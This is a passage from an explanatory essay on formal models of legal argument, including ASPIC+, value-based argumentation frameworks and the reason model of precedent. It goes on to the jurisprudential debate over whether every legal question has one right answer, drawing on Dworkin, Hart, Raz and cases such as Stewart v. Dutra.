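- ambulance → vehicle
- vehicle in the park ⇒ liable
- visitor in danger ⇒ not liable

An undermining attack contradicts an ordinary premise, as the telephone records contradict the premise that a visitor was in danger. Rebutting and undercutting attacks work like Pollock's two kinds of defeater and can target only defeasible rules. Here the arguments for "liable" and "not liable" rebut each other, and proof that the driver caused the accident himself could undercut the last rule.

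No argument can attack the step from "ambulance" to "vehicle", because it follows from a strict rule. Fallon, who reads the park rule as not covering an ambulance on an urgent call, might object, but he could not do so inside the model. He would have to ask the model's author to change the strict rule.

Leaving out a strict rule can also lead a program to accept incompatible conclusions. Modgil and Prakken imagine someone who wears a ring, and so is presumably married, but who loves parties, and so is presumably a bachelor. Without the strict rule that married people are not bachelors, the program detects no conflict and accepts both conclusions.

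Priorities then determine which attacks succeed. Modgil and Prakken call a successful attack a defeat. Undercutting attacks always succeed. Undermining and rebutting attacks succeed unless the part they attack is stronger than the attacking argument. The emergency exception outranks the general ban, so the emergency argument defeats the argument for liability but not the other way round. This is why E attacked L in the simple framework but L did not attack E. Without the ranking, both attacks would succeed, producing a stand-off as in the scooter case. Once the program has worked out the defeats, it applies Dung's definitions to them.

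A formal model has to compare two arguments at the point where they conflict, which may be a premise or an intermediate conclusion. Modgil and Prakken show that a program that ignores where an attack occurs can accept inconsistent conclusions. In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018), they identify assumptions under which a more general version of the ASPIC+ framework avoids such results.

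ASPIC+ is compatible with Alchourrón's view that legal arguments are deductive and only their premises are open to doubt. A user who agrees with him can use only strict rules and add assumptions such as "there is no exception" as ordinary premises. Modgil and Prakken prefer to keep defeasible rules, partly because people jump to conclusions and then argue about them.

### One weak step or one strong finish

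The law may tell us which of two rules has priority, but arguments often use several rules. To compare whole arguments, we need a principle for combining the priorities of their parts. Modgil and Prakken show how much depends on this choice with the example of a professor who snores in a university library. The library has three defeasible rules:

1. Someone who snores is misbehaving.
2. The library may refuse entry to anyone who misbehaves.
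3. The library may not refuse entry to a professor.

Rule 2 is the strongest and rule 1 is the weakest. There is also better evidence that the man is a professor than that he snored. The argument for refusing him entry uses rules 1 and 2, and the argument for letting him in uses rule 3.

The last-link principle compares the last defeasible rule in each argument. Rule 2 is stronger than rule 3, so the library may refuse him entry. The weakest-link principle compares all the defeasible rules and ordinary premises. Rule 1 is weaker than rule 3, and the evidence of snoring is weaker than the evidence that he is a professor, so the library must let him in.

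This second result also depends on how the two sets of rules are compared. Modgil and Prakken compared them by their weakest members, a method they call elitist. They also define a democratic method, in which one set is no stronger than another only if each of its members has a counterpart at least as strong in the other. The argument for refusing entry contains rule 2, which nothing in the other argument matches, but the argument for letting the professor in has the better evidence. Under the democratic method, neither argument is therefore weaker than the other, and the case is a stand-off.

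| Principle | Basis of the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last link | Rule 2 against rule 3 | The library may refuse entry |
| Weakest link, elitist | The weakest rule and premise on each side | The library must let him in |
| Weakest link, democratic | A counterpart for every rule and premise | Neither argument wins |

Some researchers think the last-link principle suits legal rules. In the library example, the real conflict is between the two rules about entry, and rule 1 only explains what counts as misbehaviour. Modgil and Prakken give another example with the same structure, but it uses factual generalisations instead of legal rules. A man born in Scotland is presumably Scottish, so he presumably likes whisky, but he also loves fitness, so he presumably does not like it. Here the weakest-link principle seems better, because doubt about whether he is Scottish should weaken the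 conclusion that he likes whisky.

Legal arguments usually contain both sorts of step. Courts often separate them by first deciding whether the evidence proves a fact and then treating the fact as settled when they apply the law. This fits the last-link principle well. But rule 1 interprets the word "misbehaves", so it is neither evidence nor a rule about entry. A lawyer who doubts that interpretation could reasonably think the doubt should count against refusing entry.

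### Arguing about priorities

So far the priorities have come from outside the model, but in court the parties argue about them too. Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor, in *Argumentation in legal reasoning*, explain that researchers first programmed the familiar maxims, such as preferring the more specific rule, but soon found that these settle only a minority of conflicts. Whether one rule is more specific than another can depend on what the legislator was trying to achieve. The maxims also usually apply to enacted rules, not to the reasons judges give for their decisions.

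Prakken and Sartor were the first to apply Dung's framework to law. In the system they present in *A Dialectical Model of Assessing Conflicting Arguments in Legal Reasoning*, a statement that one rule outranks another can itself be the conclusion of a defeasible argument, so opponents can attack it like any other conclusion.

Three old cases about hunting show how this works. In *Pierson v. Post*, a man was chasing a fox on open land when someone else killed it and carried it off. The hunter lost because he had never had possession of the fox. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, the plaintiff made his living by luring ducks to his pond, and a malicious neighbour scared them away with guns. The plaintiff won, although he had not caught the ducks. In *Young v. Hitchens*, a fisherman was closing his nets when a competitor sped into the gap and took the fish, and the competitor won. We can summarise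 the decisions in three rules:

- *Pierson*: if the plaintiff has not caught the animal, the defendant wins.
- *Keeble*: if the plaintiff was earning his living, the plaintiff wins.
- *Young*: if the plaintiff has not caught the animal and the defendant was competing with him, the defendant wins.

The *Pierson* rule applies to all three cases, so the outcomes make sense only if *Young* outranks *Keeble* and *Keeble* outranks *Pierson*. Bench-Capon and colleagues imagine a new case in which only the plaintiff was earning his living, and he had not yet caught the animal. The plaintiff relies on *Keeble* and argues that it has priority because it promotes economic activity. The defendant relies on *Pierson* and denies that *Keeble* has priority, because *Pierson* protects legal certainty. The plaintiff replies that economic activity matters more, since the country's prosperity depends on development.

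If the defendant has no answer, the calculation runs from the last argument back to the first. Nothing attacks the plaintiff's claim about prosperity, so economic activity outranks legal certainty. The argument that *Keeble* has priority therefore defeats the argument that it does not, and the plaintiff wins the case. If the defendant answers that investors care most about certainty, and no argument ranks the two claims, the plaintiff can no longer establish that *Keeble* has priority, and neither of the original arguments defeats the other. The parties can add further levels of argument, and Prakken and Sartor's system can check each one, but it cannot supply the reason that would settle the dispute.

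### Audiences with different values

Bench-Capon drew on the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who held that people can disagree about a decision without anyone making an error of logic or calculation. They may disagree about which rule applies, how to describe the facts or which aims matter. For example, two politicians may agree that a tax rise would increase equality and reduce enterprise, and value both goals, but vote differently because they rank them differently.

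A value-based argumentation framework extends Dung's model by labelling each argument with the value it promotes. *Value-based argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) describes these values as social purposes. An audience is a ranking of the values. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, so an attack between two arguments that promote the same value always succeeds.

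Bench-Capon applies this to a well-known moral problem. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic who is out, and uses some of hers to save his life. Four arguments bear on what he did:

- A: Hal was justified, because people may use others' property to save their lives. (life)
- B: Hal was wrong to infringe Carla's property rights. (property)
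- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. (property)
- D: A poor person should not have to die for lack of money to pay compensation, so Hal need not pay. (life)

D attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. Without the values, D defeats C, so B defeats A and Hal was not justified. An audience that ranks life above property also accepts D and B, but it rejects B's attack on A and so accepts A too. It concludes that Hal infringed Carla's rights, was justified in doing so and owes her nothing. An audience that ranks property above life rejects D's attack on C, so C defeats B. It accepts A, C and D, and concludes that Hal was justified but must pay.

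Both audiences accept A. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience accepts it, and subjectively acceptable if only some do. The model can therefore identify conclusions people should agree on despite their different values. In this case, people should agree that Hal was justified, but they can reasonably disagree about compensation.

Ranking values can also end stand-offs. Suppose the officer's argument about the scooter promotes safety, while the rider's promotes freedom to use the park. An audience that puts safety first accepts only the officer's argument, and one that puts freedom first accepts only the rider's. Bench-Capon proves that each audience has exactly one preferred extension if the framework contains no circle of attacks among arguments that all promote the same value. But finding the arguments that every audience accepts may require checking every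 ranking, and the number of rankings rises from two with two values to 120 with five.

All audiences must accept the same facts. If someone objects that Hal put Carla's life at risk, and it turns out that she had plenty of insulin, the objection fails for every audience. Bench-Capon ensures this by treating fact as a value that every audience must rank highest. This works for established facts, but many parties go to court because they disagree about what happened.

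The model is also cruder than Alexy's balancing in one respect, because it ranks values without measuring how much is at stake. An audience that puts life above property must favour life even when the danger to it is tiny and the loss of property is enormous. Still, the model explains how two judges can accept the same facts, consider the same arguments and reach opposite results without either reasoning badly. For this reason, Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley use value-based frameworks to model a body of case law in *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument*.

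### What the computation leaves open

Once someone has fixed the premises, rules, priorities, method of comparison and semantics, a program can compute the status of every argument. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) compared two independently written ASPIC+ programs on 11,400 such theories and found that they agreed on every status it checked. An answer can be as clearly correct or incorrect as in arithmetic, but only relative to the theory that someone entered. TOAST, another program for ASPIC+, shows users this dependence by asking them to choose a semantics and either the last-link or the weakest-link principle before it answers a query.

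These choices can have legal consequences. Governatori and Maher imagine a case with two equally reliable pieces of evidence, one suggesting that the defendant was responsible for a crime and the other that he wasn't. The law presumes he is not guilty unless someone proves he was responsible. In some logics, the doubt affects only the question of responsibility. Since nothing proves he was responsible, the presumption applies and he is not guilty. In other logics, the doubt extends to the question of guilt, and no conclusion about it follows.

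Now suppose that the law also compensates defendants who are found innocent. The first kind of logic awards this man compensation, although nobody has refuted the evidence against him. The second cannot decide whether to compensate him. Governatori and Maher find both results unsatisfactory. They let whoever writes the rules use the stricter logic for guilt and the other for compensation, so the man gets no compensation. They justify this choice with a legal argument about what proof beyond reasonable doubt ought to mean, not with a calculation.

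In a Dutch case of 1990, a 37-year-old nurse had married a wealthy patient of 97 and killed her five weeks later. The statutes on matrimonial property gave him a share of the estate, but the court refused to apply them because the result would be manifestly unjust. Hage and the Dutch researcher Bart Verheij developed a logic that decides such cases by weighing the reasons for applying a rule against the reasons for not applying it. With the same logic, the nurse loses if we enter the court's view that the reasons against were stronger, and wins if we enter the view that Judge Gray took of Elmer Palmer's inheritance.

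Sometimes the parties disagree about only one premise. In an example that Bench-Capon and colleagues adapt from Anne Gardner's early legal program, a buyer asks for a carload of salt. The seller offers it for cash on delivery. The buyer replies "I accept", but on a form that allows payment thirty days later. Under one rule, a statement of acceptance counts as an acceptance, but under another it does not if its terms differ from those of the offer. Gardner's program classified a question as hard if its rules gave no answer, or gave conflicting answers that it could not rank.

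Thomas Gordon's *Pleadings Game*, a later program, let the two sides state which claims they conceded and which they denied. In one version of the salt dispute, the seller concedes that the rule about differing terms has priority but denies that the buyer's form contained the later payment date. There is no contract on the arguments entered, and a program that checked only the logic would classify the case as easy, even though a court would still have to find out what the form said.

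If the parties agree about the form but dispute the priority, a judge has to rank the two rules. If she preferred the rule about differing terms, Gardner's program would add her ruling as a precedent and give it priority from then on. The next dispute over an acceptance on different terms would then be easy to decide, and there would be no contract. The American philosopher John Horty has developed a general account of precedent along these lines, in which each decision adds to an ordering of reasons that later courts must respect.

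## How far do past cases fix the answer?

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court that settles a disputed point of law also settles it, to some extent, for later courts. If each decision adds to a ranking of reasons, as Horty proposes, a question with several defensible answers might have fewer as judges decide more cases. Whether this happens depends on how strictly a decision binds later judges and how easily they can avoid following it.

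### Following, distinguishing and overruling

A precedent is a decision on a disputed point of law that later courts must treat as part of the law. Most judgments create no precedent, because the parties dispute only the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* emphasises that common-law judges must follow a binding precedent even if they think it was wrong. French judges officially only apply legislation, but lawyers still cite a vast body of decisions on the civil code's five short articles about civil wrongs.

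The binding part of a precedent is its *ratio decidendi*, the ruling on the point of law together with the facts on which that ruling depends. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives trust property to someone who pays nothing for it and doesn't know the transfer is wrongful. A court rules that anyone who receives trust property in breach of trust, without paying, must return it. A later court must follow this ruling in a case with the same facts.

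Suppose the next recipient has used the property as security for a loan. The ruling covers her too, but the court may distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because of a difference in the facts. It could rule that recipients who have relied on the gift to their detriment may keep it. Two formal limits apply. The court must keep the conditions of the earlier ruling and add to them, and its narrower ruling must still support the earlier result on the earlier facts.

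Overruling goes further and deprives a precedent of its force, so only some courts may do it. The English Court of Appeal cannot overrule the country's highest court, but it can distinguish that court's decisions. If precedents lay down rules, this power to distinguish is odd, because it lets junior judges rewrite the rules of senior ones. To explain it, the legal philosopher Grant Lamond argued in 2005 that a court decides only that, on the facts before it, the reasons for one side outweighed those for the other. The first court in the trust example never weighed a loan, so a later court can weigh one without implying that the first court made a mistake. The later court cannot use the recipient's good faith to distinguish the case, because the first court knew about it and ruled against him anyway.

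### Cases as lists of factors

Researchers in artificial intelligence had been describing precedents in a similar way since the 1980s. Kevin Ashley's program HYPO compared trade secret disputes by the kinds of fact that strengthen one side or the other. Vincent Aleven's CATO, from the 1990s, used a simpler version in which each such fact, called a factor, is either present or absent.

Two of the cases in this research, *Yokana* and *American Precision*, also appear in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021). In both, a former employee had brought the plaintiff's product information to the defendant, which favours the plaintiff, but people could have discovered the secret by taking the product apart, which favours the defendant. In *Yokana* the plaintiff had also disclosed the secret to outsiders, and the defendant won. In *American Precision* the defendant knew the information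 was confidential, and the plaintiff won.

In a new dispute with all four factors, the plaintiff might cite *American Precision*, which shares three of them. The defendant could distinguish that case because nobody had told outsiders the secret, and cite *Yokana*, which also shares three, as a counterexample. The plaintiff could then distinguish *Yokana* because the defendant in that case did not know the information was confidential. HYPO counts one precedent as more on point than another only if it shares with the new case every factor the other shares, plus at least one more. Neither precedent meets this condition, so the comparison doesn't favor either side, and each has a respectable argument.

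Aleven built CATO to teach law students, and he linked its factors to more general issues so that students could argue about how much a difference matters. For instance, a plaintiff could play down the disclosure to outsiders by showing that the outsiders had promised to keep the secret. Ashley and Aleven wanted their programs to generate good arguments, but they did not define when precedents leave a judge no choice.

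### The reason model

Horty turned Lamond's proposal into a definition that does this. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, writes a case as c = ⟨X, R, s⟩. X is the set of all the factors in the case, s is the winning side, and R is the reason the court gave, which consists of one or more factors that favour s. The decision then creates a ranking of reasons:

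$$U <_c V \quad \text{if} \quad U \subseteq X^{\bar{s}} \ \text{ and } \ R \subseteq V$$

Here U is any reason made up of the losing side's factors in that case, and V is any reason for the winning side that includes R. This means that the court's reason, like any stronger reason for the same side, outranks every reason the losing side had in that case. A set of cases is inconsistent if U ranks below V in one case and V ranks below U in another.

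A court may decide a new case for one side if it can give a reason for that decision that keeps the whole collection of cases consistent. An outcome is required, and its opposite forbidden, if no reason for the opposite outcome would keep the cases consistent. If the court could consistently decide for either side, both outcomes are permitted and neither is required. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) marks such situations with a question mark and describes the judge as free to develop the law in either direction.

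Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, apply the model to the ban on vehicles in the park. A court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it has a motor and can reach speeds that endanger pedestrians, although people ride it for recreation. If we call these factors "danger" and "recreation", the decision creates the ranking

$$\{\text{recreation}\} < \{\text{danger}\}$$

Suppose the next case concerns a fast motorised scooter, which has the same two factors as the moped, danger and recreation. Letting it in because of the recreation would rank recreation above danger and contradict the moped decision, so the judge must treat the scooter as a vehicle. A child's slow tricycle has only the recreational factor, so there is no basis for banning it. An ambulance is fast enough to be dangerous, but it is answering an emergency, a factor no court has weighed. The judge could keep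 the ambulance out by ranking danger above emergency, or let it in by ranking emergency above danger, and either ranking would be consistent with the moped decision.

| Arrival | Factors for the ban | Factors against it | Applying the ban is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast scooter | Danger | Recreation | Required |
| Slow tricycle | None | Recreation | Forbidden |
| Ambulance on a call | Danger | Emergency | Permitted, and so is not applying it |

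If the judge lets the ambulance in, later judges must also admit a fire engine with the same two factors. Mullins calls distinguishing constructive because a judge who departs from one precedent leaves later judges with less freedom.

The tricycle's result follows from the absence of any factor favouring a ban, not from the moped case. If the council argued that tricycles block narrow paths, and the court accepted obstruction as a factor, either outcome would be permitted. Keeping the ambulance out is permitted only in the sense that it is consistent with earlier decisions. Few lawyers would defend it, given the purpose of the by-law and the value of a life, but the ranking includes neither of these. So there can be more permitted outcomes than defensible ones.

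### Which reason did the earlier court give?

Suppose the moped was also noisy, which favoured the ban, but the court relied only on the danger. A later case involves a quiet electric scooter that is just as fast. Under the reason model, the judge must exclude the scooter, because danger alone outranks recreation.

Horty also describes a result model, which leaves out the reason the court gave. Under this model, a precedent requires an outcome only if the new facts are at least as strong for the winning side, meaning that the new case contains every factor that helped the winner and no additional factor that helps the loser. The quiet scooter lacks the noise, so the judge may decide either way. The same precedent leaves one permitted answer or two, depending on whether lawyers treat the court's stated reason as binding.

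Judges sometimes move from the stricter reading to the looser one by reinterpreting a precedent. In the park example, a judge might say that the court had really excluded the moped because it was both fast and noisy. Mullins gives an example from English employment law, where an old doctrine protected employers from liability when one employee injured another. The House of Lords avoided this doctrine by confining earlier precedents to employees engaged in the same activity. Horty regards this as disguised overruling. Mullins calls it constrained overruling, because the judge removes part of the ranking but still has to accept the facts and outcome of the earlier case.

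Mullins proves that if judges could reinterpret every precedent in this way, the reason model would constrain them no more than the result model does. He suggests that repetition makes this harder in practice. Suppose a second court had used danger alone to exclude a fast, silent bicycle. A judge who wants to admit the quiet scooter must now reinterpret both decisions, and she cannot say that noise was essential to the second. She could rely on some other detail of the bicycle case, but she would look opportunistic. Mullins thinks her decision would then be hard to justify but still formally permissible, so her freedom depends partly on what other lawyers will accept.

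### Do precedents close open questions?

Heydari and Leowald argue that as courts rank more reasons, there are fewer cases in which an outcome is permitted but not required, so open texture may gradually give way to questions whose answers a computer can check. The number of such cases must fall if lawyers keep to a fixed list of factors and courts only add consistent decisions, because each decision adds to the ranking and removes nothing from it, so an outcome that was once required stays required.

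But the list of factors can grow. With only danger and recreation on it, just one combination has reasons on both sides, and the moped decision settled that one. Adding emergency creates two more. One is the ambulance, and the other combines all three factors, as when a doctor riding her moped for fun gets a call to help the visitor by the pond. If the court admits the ambulance, it settles both cases, because excluding the doctor would rank danger above emergency. If it excludes the ambulance, the doctor's case remains open, since no court has decided whether emergency and recreation together outweigh danger. Each new factor doubles the number of possible combinations, so a new machine, or just a new argument, can reopen a topic that seemed settled.

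In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) studied 461 decisions by American state appeal courts between 1970 and 2005 on the use of the economic loss rule in construction disputes. The rule limits claims in tort for purely financial harm. The law did not settle over those 35 years, and it developed differently in different states. The differences between states are no objection to the reason model, because one state's courts do not bind another's. The failure to settle is a stronger objection, but the study covers only one rule, and other areas of law may be more settled.

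Precedents can also contradict one another. Suppose a judge unaware of the moped case admits a fast electric bicycle because its rider is out for fun. The owner of the fast scooter can now cite the bicycle case, and the council can cite the moped case. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an abstract example of the same difficulty, in which one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and another for the defendant. The definitions of "required" and "permitted" above assume that the existing cases are consistent, so they give no guidance here. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) proposes that a court may discard a decision whose judges overlooked a binding precedent from a higher court, although a lower court may not ignore that decision. A court could therefore discard the bicycle decision if a higher court had decided the moped case. If the two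 judges had equal rank, lawyers would need another way to choose between the decisions.

The hardest problem may be deciding what the factors are. In one case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although she had no contract with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the product was a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use and something that could cause injury if carelessly made. Each description is true, and each extends the precedent to a different range of products. A lawyer can look to the court's reasoning to choose between them, but it does not always settle the choice.

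The moped decision has the same ambiguity. The court mentioned a motor and a dangerous speed. If the reason requires both, the decision leaves open whether to exclude a racing bicycle, which has no motor. If the motor mattered only because it made the moped dangerously fast, the judge must exclude the bicycle too. Horty's method gives a definite result under either description, but someone has to choose the description first, and two careful lawyers could choose differently. They could also disagree about what speed is dangerous, and a factor that is simply present or absent cannot express that disagreement. Horty and others have extended the model to facts that vary by degree.

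### The dredge in Boston Harbor

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Stewart v. Dutra Construction Co.* (2005) concerned the *Super Scoop*, a dredge that was digging a trench for a road tunnel under Boston Harbor. It was a floating platform with a captain and crew, but it could hardly propel itself. It moved 30 to 50 feet every couple of hours by pulling on its anchors and cables. Willard Stewart, an engineer who maintained it, was badly hurt when the dredge collided with one of the scows that carried the mud away. He could sue his employer for negligence as a seaman only if the dredge was a "vessel".

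The First Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Boston, had ruled on this kind of question in 1992. The full court held that workers on a floating structure whose main business was not navigation or commerce counted as seamen only if the structure was actually in transit when they were injured. The *Super Scoop*'s main business was digging, and it was stationary at the time of the accident. The trial judge therefore ruled against Stewart, and the appeal judges upheld the ruling because they considered themselves bound by the 1992 decision.

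The Supreme Court reversed them without dissent. Justice Thomas relied on a statutory definition dating from 1873, under which a vessel is any watercraft "used, or capable of being used, as a means of transportation on water". The definition contains nothing about a craft's main purpose or whether it is moving at a particular moment, so Thomas rejected both parts of the First Circuit's test. He also cited decisions going back to 1884 that had treated dredges as vessels, including a 1907 Supreme Court opinion.

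Nobody disputed the relevant facts, and the statute did not change between the two rulings. The appeal judges described the dredge's movements as incidental to construction work, while Thomas described them as carrying workers and equipment across the harbour. Precedent required the First Circuit to hold that the dredge was not a vessel, but in the same lawsuit that was the wrong answer in the Supreme Court. Whether precedent leaves a question with one answer therefore depends on the court as well as the facts and the date. In 2000, one lawyer could have told Stewart that he would lose in the First Circuit and another that the dredge was a vessel, and both would have been giving him good advice.

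The decision unsettled other classifications too. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had held in an earlier case that an unpowered floating barge was not a vessel, but after *Stewart* it had to reconsider the question in *Holmes v. Atlantic Sounding*.

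## Does every legal question have one right answer?

If the *Super Scoop* was already a vessel before the Supreme Court ruled that it was, the First Circuit got the law wrong, even though it properly followed its own precedent. If it wasn't, the Supreme Court's decision created the answer. The difference matters to anyone who scores legal answers, because a ruling can report a right answer only if one already existed.

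The same issue divided the Supreme Court in *Loper Bright* (2024), which ended judicial deference to government agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The majority held that every statute has a "single, best meaning". Justice Kagan, dissenting, thought that Congress's instructions sometimes don't settle the question, which leaves a policy choice. Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, tentatively defends a broad version of the majority's view, that American law directs judges to one outcome in all or nearly all cases. He acknowledges that most legal scholars reject it.

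### Discretion and gaps

Hart was the most influential defender of the view that the law does not settle every case. He held that judges have discretion in a rule's penumbra, meaning that the law requires neither decision and they have to choose. He restated this view in his posthumous 1994 postscript to *The Concept of Law*. In his account, a judge who fills a gap makes new law, but the surrounding law narrows her choice, and she must decide for general reasons, as a conscientious legislator would. She will usually look for an analogy in existing law, but Hart thought this only postponed the choice, because different analogies can support different results.

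The legal philosopher Joseph Raz traced gaps in the law to the purpose of authority. A by-law about vehicles is useful partly because people can find out what it requires without reopening the debate that the council meant it to end. Raz therefore held that we must be able to identify law from social facts, such as what a legislature enacted or a court decided, without moral argument. In "Legal Reasons, Sources, and Gaps" (1979), he argued that the law's silence creates no gap, because the law permits whatever it does not forbid. If no by-law mentions kites, people may fly them. Gaps appear where the sources are unclear, as with the scooter, or where they conflict and nothing determines which prevails. A judge may have a legal duty to decide such a case by moral argument, but in Raz's view the decision makes new law.

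### Tom and Tim's Sunday contract

In *No Right Answer?* (later reprinted as "Is There Really No Right Answer in Hard Cases?"), Dworkin (1978) imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The public is divided over whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and few of the legislators thought about it. Dworkin argues that the case may still have a right answer.

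He starts from how lawyers talk. They treat every contract as either valid, so that a judge has a duty to enforce it, or invalid, so that she has a duty not to. A legal system could have a third category of "inchoate" contracts, perhaps those made by people aged between sixteen and twenty, which judges could enforce or not as they thought best. But lawyers in Britain and the United States don't use such a category. They do recognise discretion elsewhere, such as when a statute allows any sentence from three to five years.

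Someone might accept that there is no third category and still deny that either answer is true. A man on the border of middle age belongs to no third group, but it may be a mistake to say either that he is middle-aged or that he isn't. "Sacrilegious" seems vague in the same way. Dworkin replies that a vague word need not produce vague law. If judges followed a rule that a vague statute changes the law only in the cases it clearly covers, Tom's contract would be valid. Dworkin doesn't recommend this rule, but it shows that a statute's effect depends on methods of interpretation as well as on what its words mean.

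He makes a more technical reply to legal positivists such as Hart and Raz, who hold that law exists only because of what people have done or decided. Let p stand for "Tom's contract is valid" and L(p) for "lawmakers have done something that makes it valid". There seems to be a gap whenever lawmakers have done nothing either way, so that L(p) and L(¬p) are both false. But if p is true exactly when L(p) is true, then

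$$p \leftrightarrow L(p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lnot p \leftrightarrow \lnot L(p)$$

If lawmakers have done nothing to make the contract valid, it is invalid, and there is no gap. To keep the gap, a positivist has to say that lawyers may assert p if L(p) is true, may deny p if L(¬p) is true, and may do neither if neither is true. Dworkin accepts that a legal system could work like this, but says that whether ours does depends on legal practice. His argument is less effective against Raz, who already agreed that the law's silence leaves no gap.

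Dworkin illustrates the choice between kinds of practice with a literary game in which scholars discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person. Under strict rules, they may assert only what Dickens wrote and what follows from it, so they cannot say whether David had an affair with his schoolfellow Steerforth. Under looser rules for discussing the same novel, they may assert whatever best explains everything Dickens wrote about David, and the question probably has an answer.

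Dworkin thinks law resembles the looser game. A legal proposition is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it better than it supports the opposite. He compares justifications by fit and by political morality. A theory fits well if someone who held it would have enacted much of the law that lawyers take as settled. If two theories fit equally well, the better one comes closer to capturing the rights people really have. If the legislature that banned sacrilegious contracts also allows shops to open on Sundays, and courts enforce claims for Sunday wages, a theory that condemns all Sunday business fits badly, which helps Tom's case.

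In "Hard Cases" (1975), Dworkin gave this task to an imaginary judge called Hercules, who has unlimited time and ability. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he developed the idea into a general theory that judges should interpret the law, as far as possible, as one coherent set of principles. As the Australian legal journal Hearsay notes, ordinary judges lack the time and talents of Hercules, so Dworkin's theory does not imply that most of them will reach the right answer.

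### Can a legal answer be true if nobody can prove it?

Many people think that if competent lawyers still disagree when all the evidence is in, their question has no right answer. This view assumes what Dworkin calls the demonstrability thesis. According to that thesis, a proposition can be true only if anyone who understood it, and knew all the facts about the physical world and about people's thoughts and behaviour, would be irrational not to accept it.

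Ronald Dworkin compares a disputed point of law to whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower. Nobody can prove the answer, but either he did or he didn't. The comparison shows that a claim can be true even when people are uncertain about it. It doesn't refute the demonstrability thesis, which holds that a claim can't be true if it still can't be proved once all the relevant facts are known. Historians lack evidence about Richard, whereas lawyers disputing a point of law may have all the evidence there is.

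The literary game is a better test. The scholars have read the same novel and disagree about Steerforth, but they recognise good arguments on the other side and can rank them. Dworkin imagines a philosopher who tells them that no answer can be better than another when reasonable people disagree. After listening to them, the philosopher would probably form his own opinion about Steerforth and defend it with reasons. He would then find it hard to maintain that nobody can have reasons for such opinions.

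This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that there is no right answer because there is no proof of one. But it does not show that there is a right answer, because people with the same training could share a sense of what counts as a good argument even if no answer were correct. Dworkin admits he has not shown that every argument against right answers must fail.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie objected to the moral part of Dworkin's theory in "The Third Theory of Law" (1977). He argued that if the law depends on which justification is morally best, and moral judgements are partly subjective, then judgements about what the law is must be partly subjective too. Dworkin had already noted that a moral sceptic would ignore political morality and conclude that there was no right answer wherever two theories fitted equally well.

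Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, defends Dworkin by arguing that the logic of moral discourse has objective truth built into it. But Mackie had already accepted in *Ethics* (1977) that people talk as if moral claims were objectively true, and he thought they were mistaken. Evidence about how lawyers or literary scholars argue therefore cannot refute him. However, his objection depends on his view of morality, which many philosophers reject. A developer who needs to mark an answer to Tom's case has to do so while philosophers still disagree.

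### Ties and incommensurable values

Dworkin expected ties to be so rare "as to be exotic" in a developed legal system. With so much settled law, two theories that give different answers will seldom fit it equally well, and to tie they would also have to be equally good morally. For an old-fashioned utilitarian, both would have to produce exactly the same balance of pleasure over pain.

This reasoning assumes that we can place both theories on one scale. When values are incommensurable, no common scale measures them, so neither option is better and the two aren't equal either. Raz gave a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a judge must decide whether a brass band may rehearse for two hours in the park beside a hospital. She can allow the rehearsal (A) or stop it (B), and after careful thought she finds neither better. The band then offers to finish five minutes early,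 and allowing this shorter rehearsal (A+) is slightly better all round than A. If A and B were equal, A+ would be better than B. So if she still finds neither A+ nor B better, A and B were not equal.

Unlike an exact tie, which the smallest change would break, this kind of stand-off can survive many changes, so there could be a wide range of cases in which neither side has the better argument. More settled law wouldn't necessarily reduce that range, because it might add considerations that can't be measured on a common scale. The same difficulty can arise within Dworkin's theory if one interpretation fits past decisions better and another is more just. He acknowledges that incommensurability might leave a hard case without a right answer, but he doesn't estimate how often.

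Capps replies that there may be a precise point at which one value outweighs the other, even if nobody can locate it. On this view, the judge who thinks that five minutes make no difference has failed to notice the point at which they do. This is possible, but it gives us no reason to think that stand-offs are rare.

Capps also cites as evidence the sanctions American judges have faced for tossing coins to decide close questions. He asks what these judges did that was legally wrong if the law required neither outcome. Raz answered that a judge must choose the morally best outcome when the law does not determine one. Capps replies that this duty is itself a legal norm, so if it leads to one outcome, the law does determine the outcome.

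A simpler explanation is that a judge can have a duty to consider the reasons even when they leave more than one acceptable result. One of the judges, in New York, had tossed a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. It seems unlikely that the law required exactly one of these terms, but the judge plausibly still owed the defendant a decision based on reasons. Capps also points out that judicial opinions nearly always present their result as the one the law requires. Hart had answered a similar argument in his postscript by observing that some eminent judges admit to making law.

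### A rule for each side

Some writers think the law leaves far more open than Hart thought. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued in 1950 that there are opposing canons of interpretation on almost every point, and he listed 28 pairs. *AI and Legal Argumentation* (Eliot, 2020) reproduces several. One canon forbids courts to go beyond a statute's text, while the opposing canon allows them to do so to achieve the statute's purpose. In *Riggs*, Judge Gray could have cited the first and Judge Earl the second. Another pair makes punctuation decisive when a statute has two possible readings, but not when following the punctuation would override the plain meaning.

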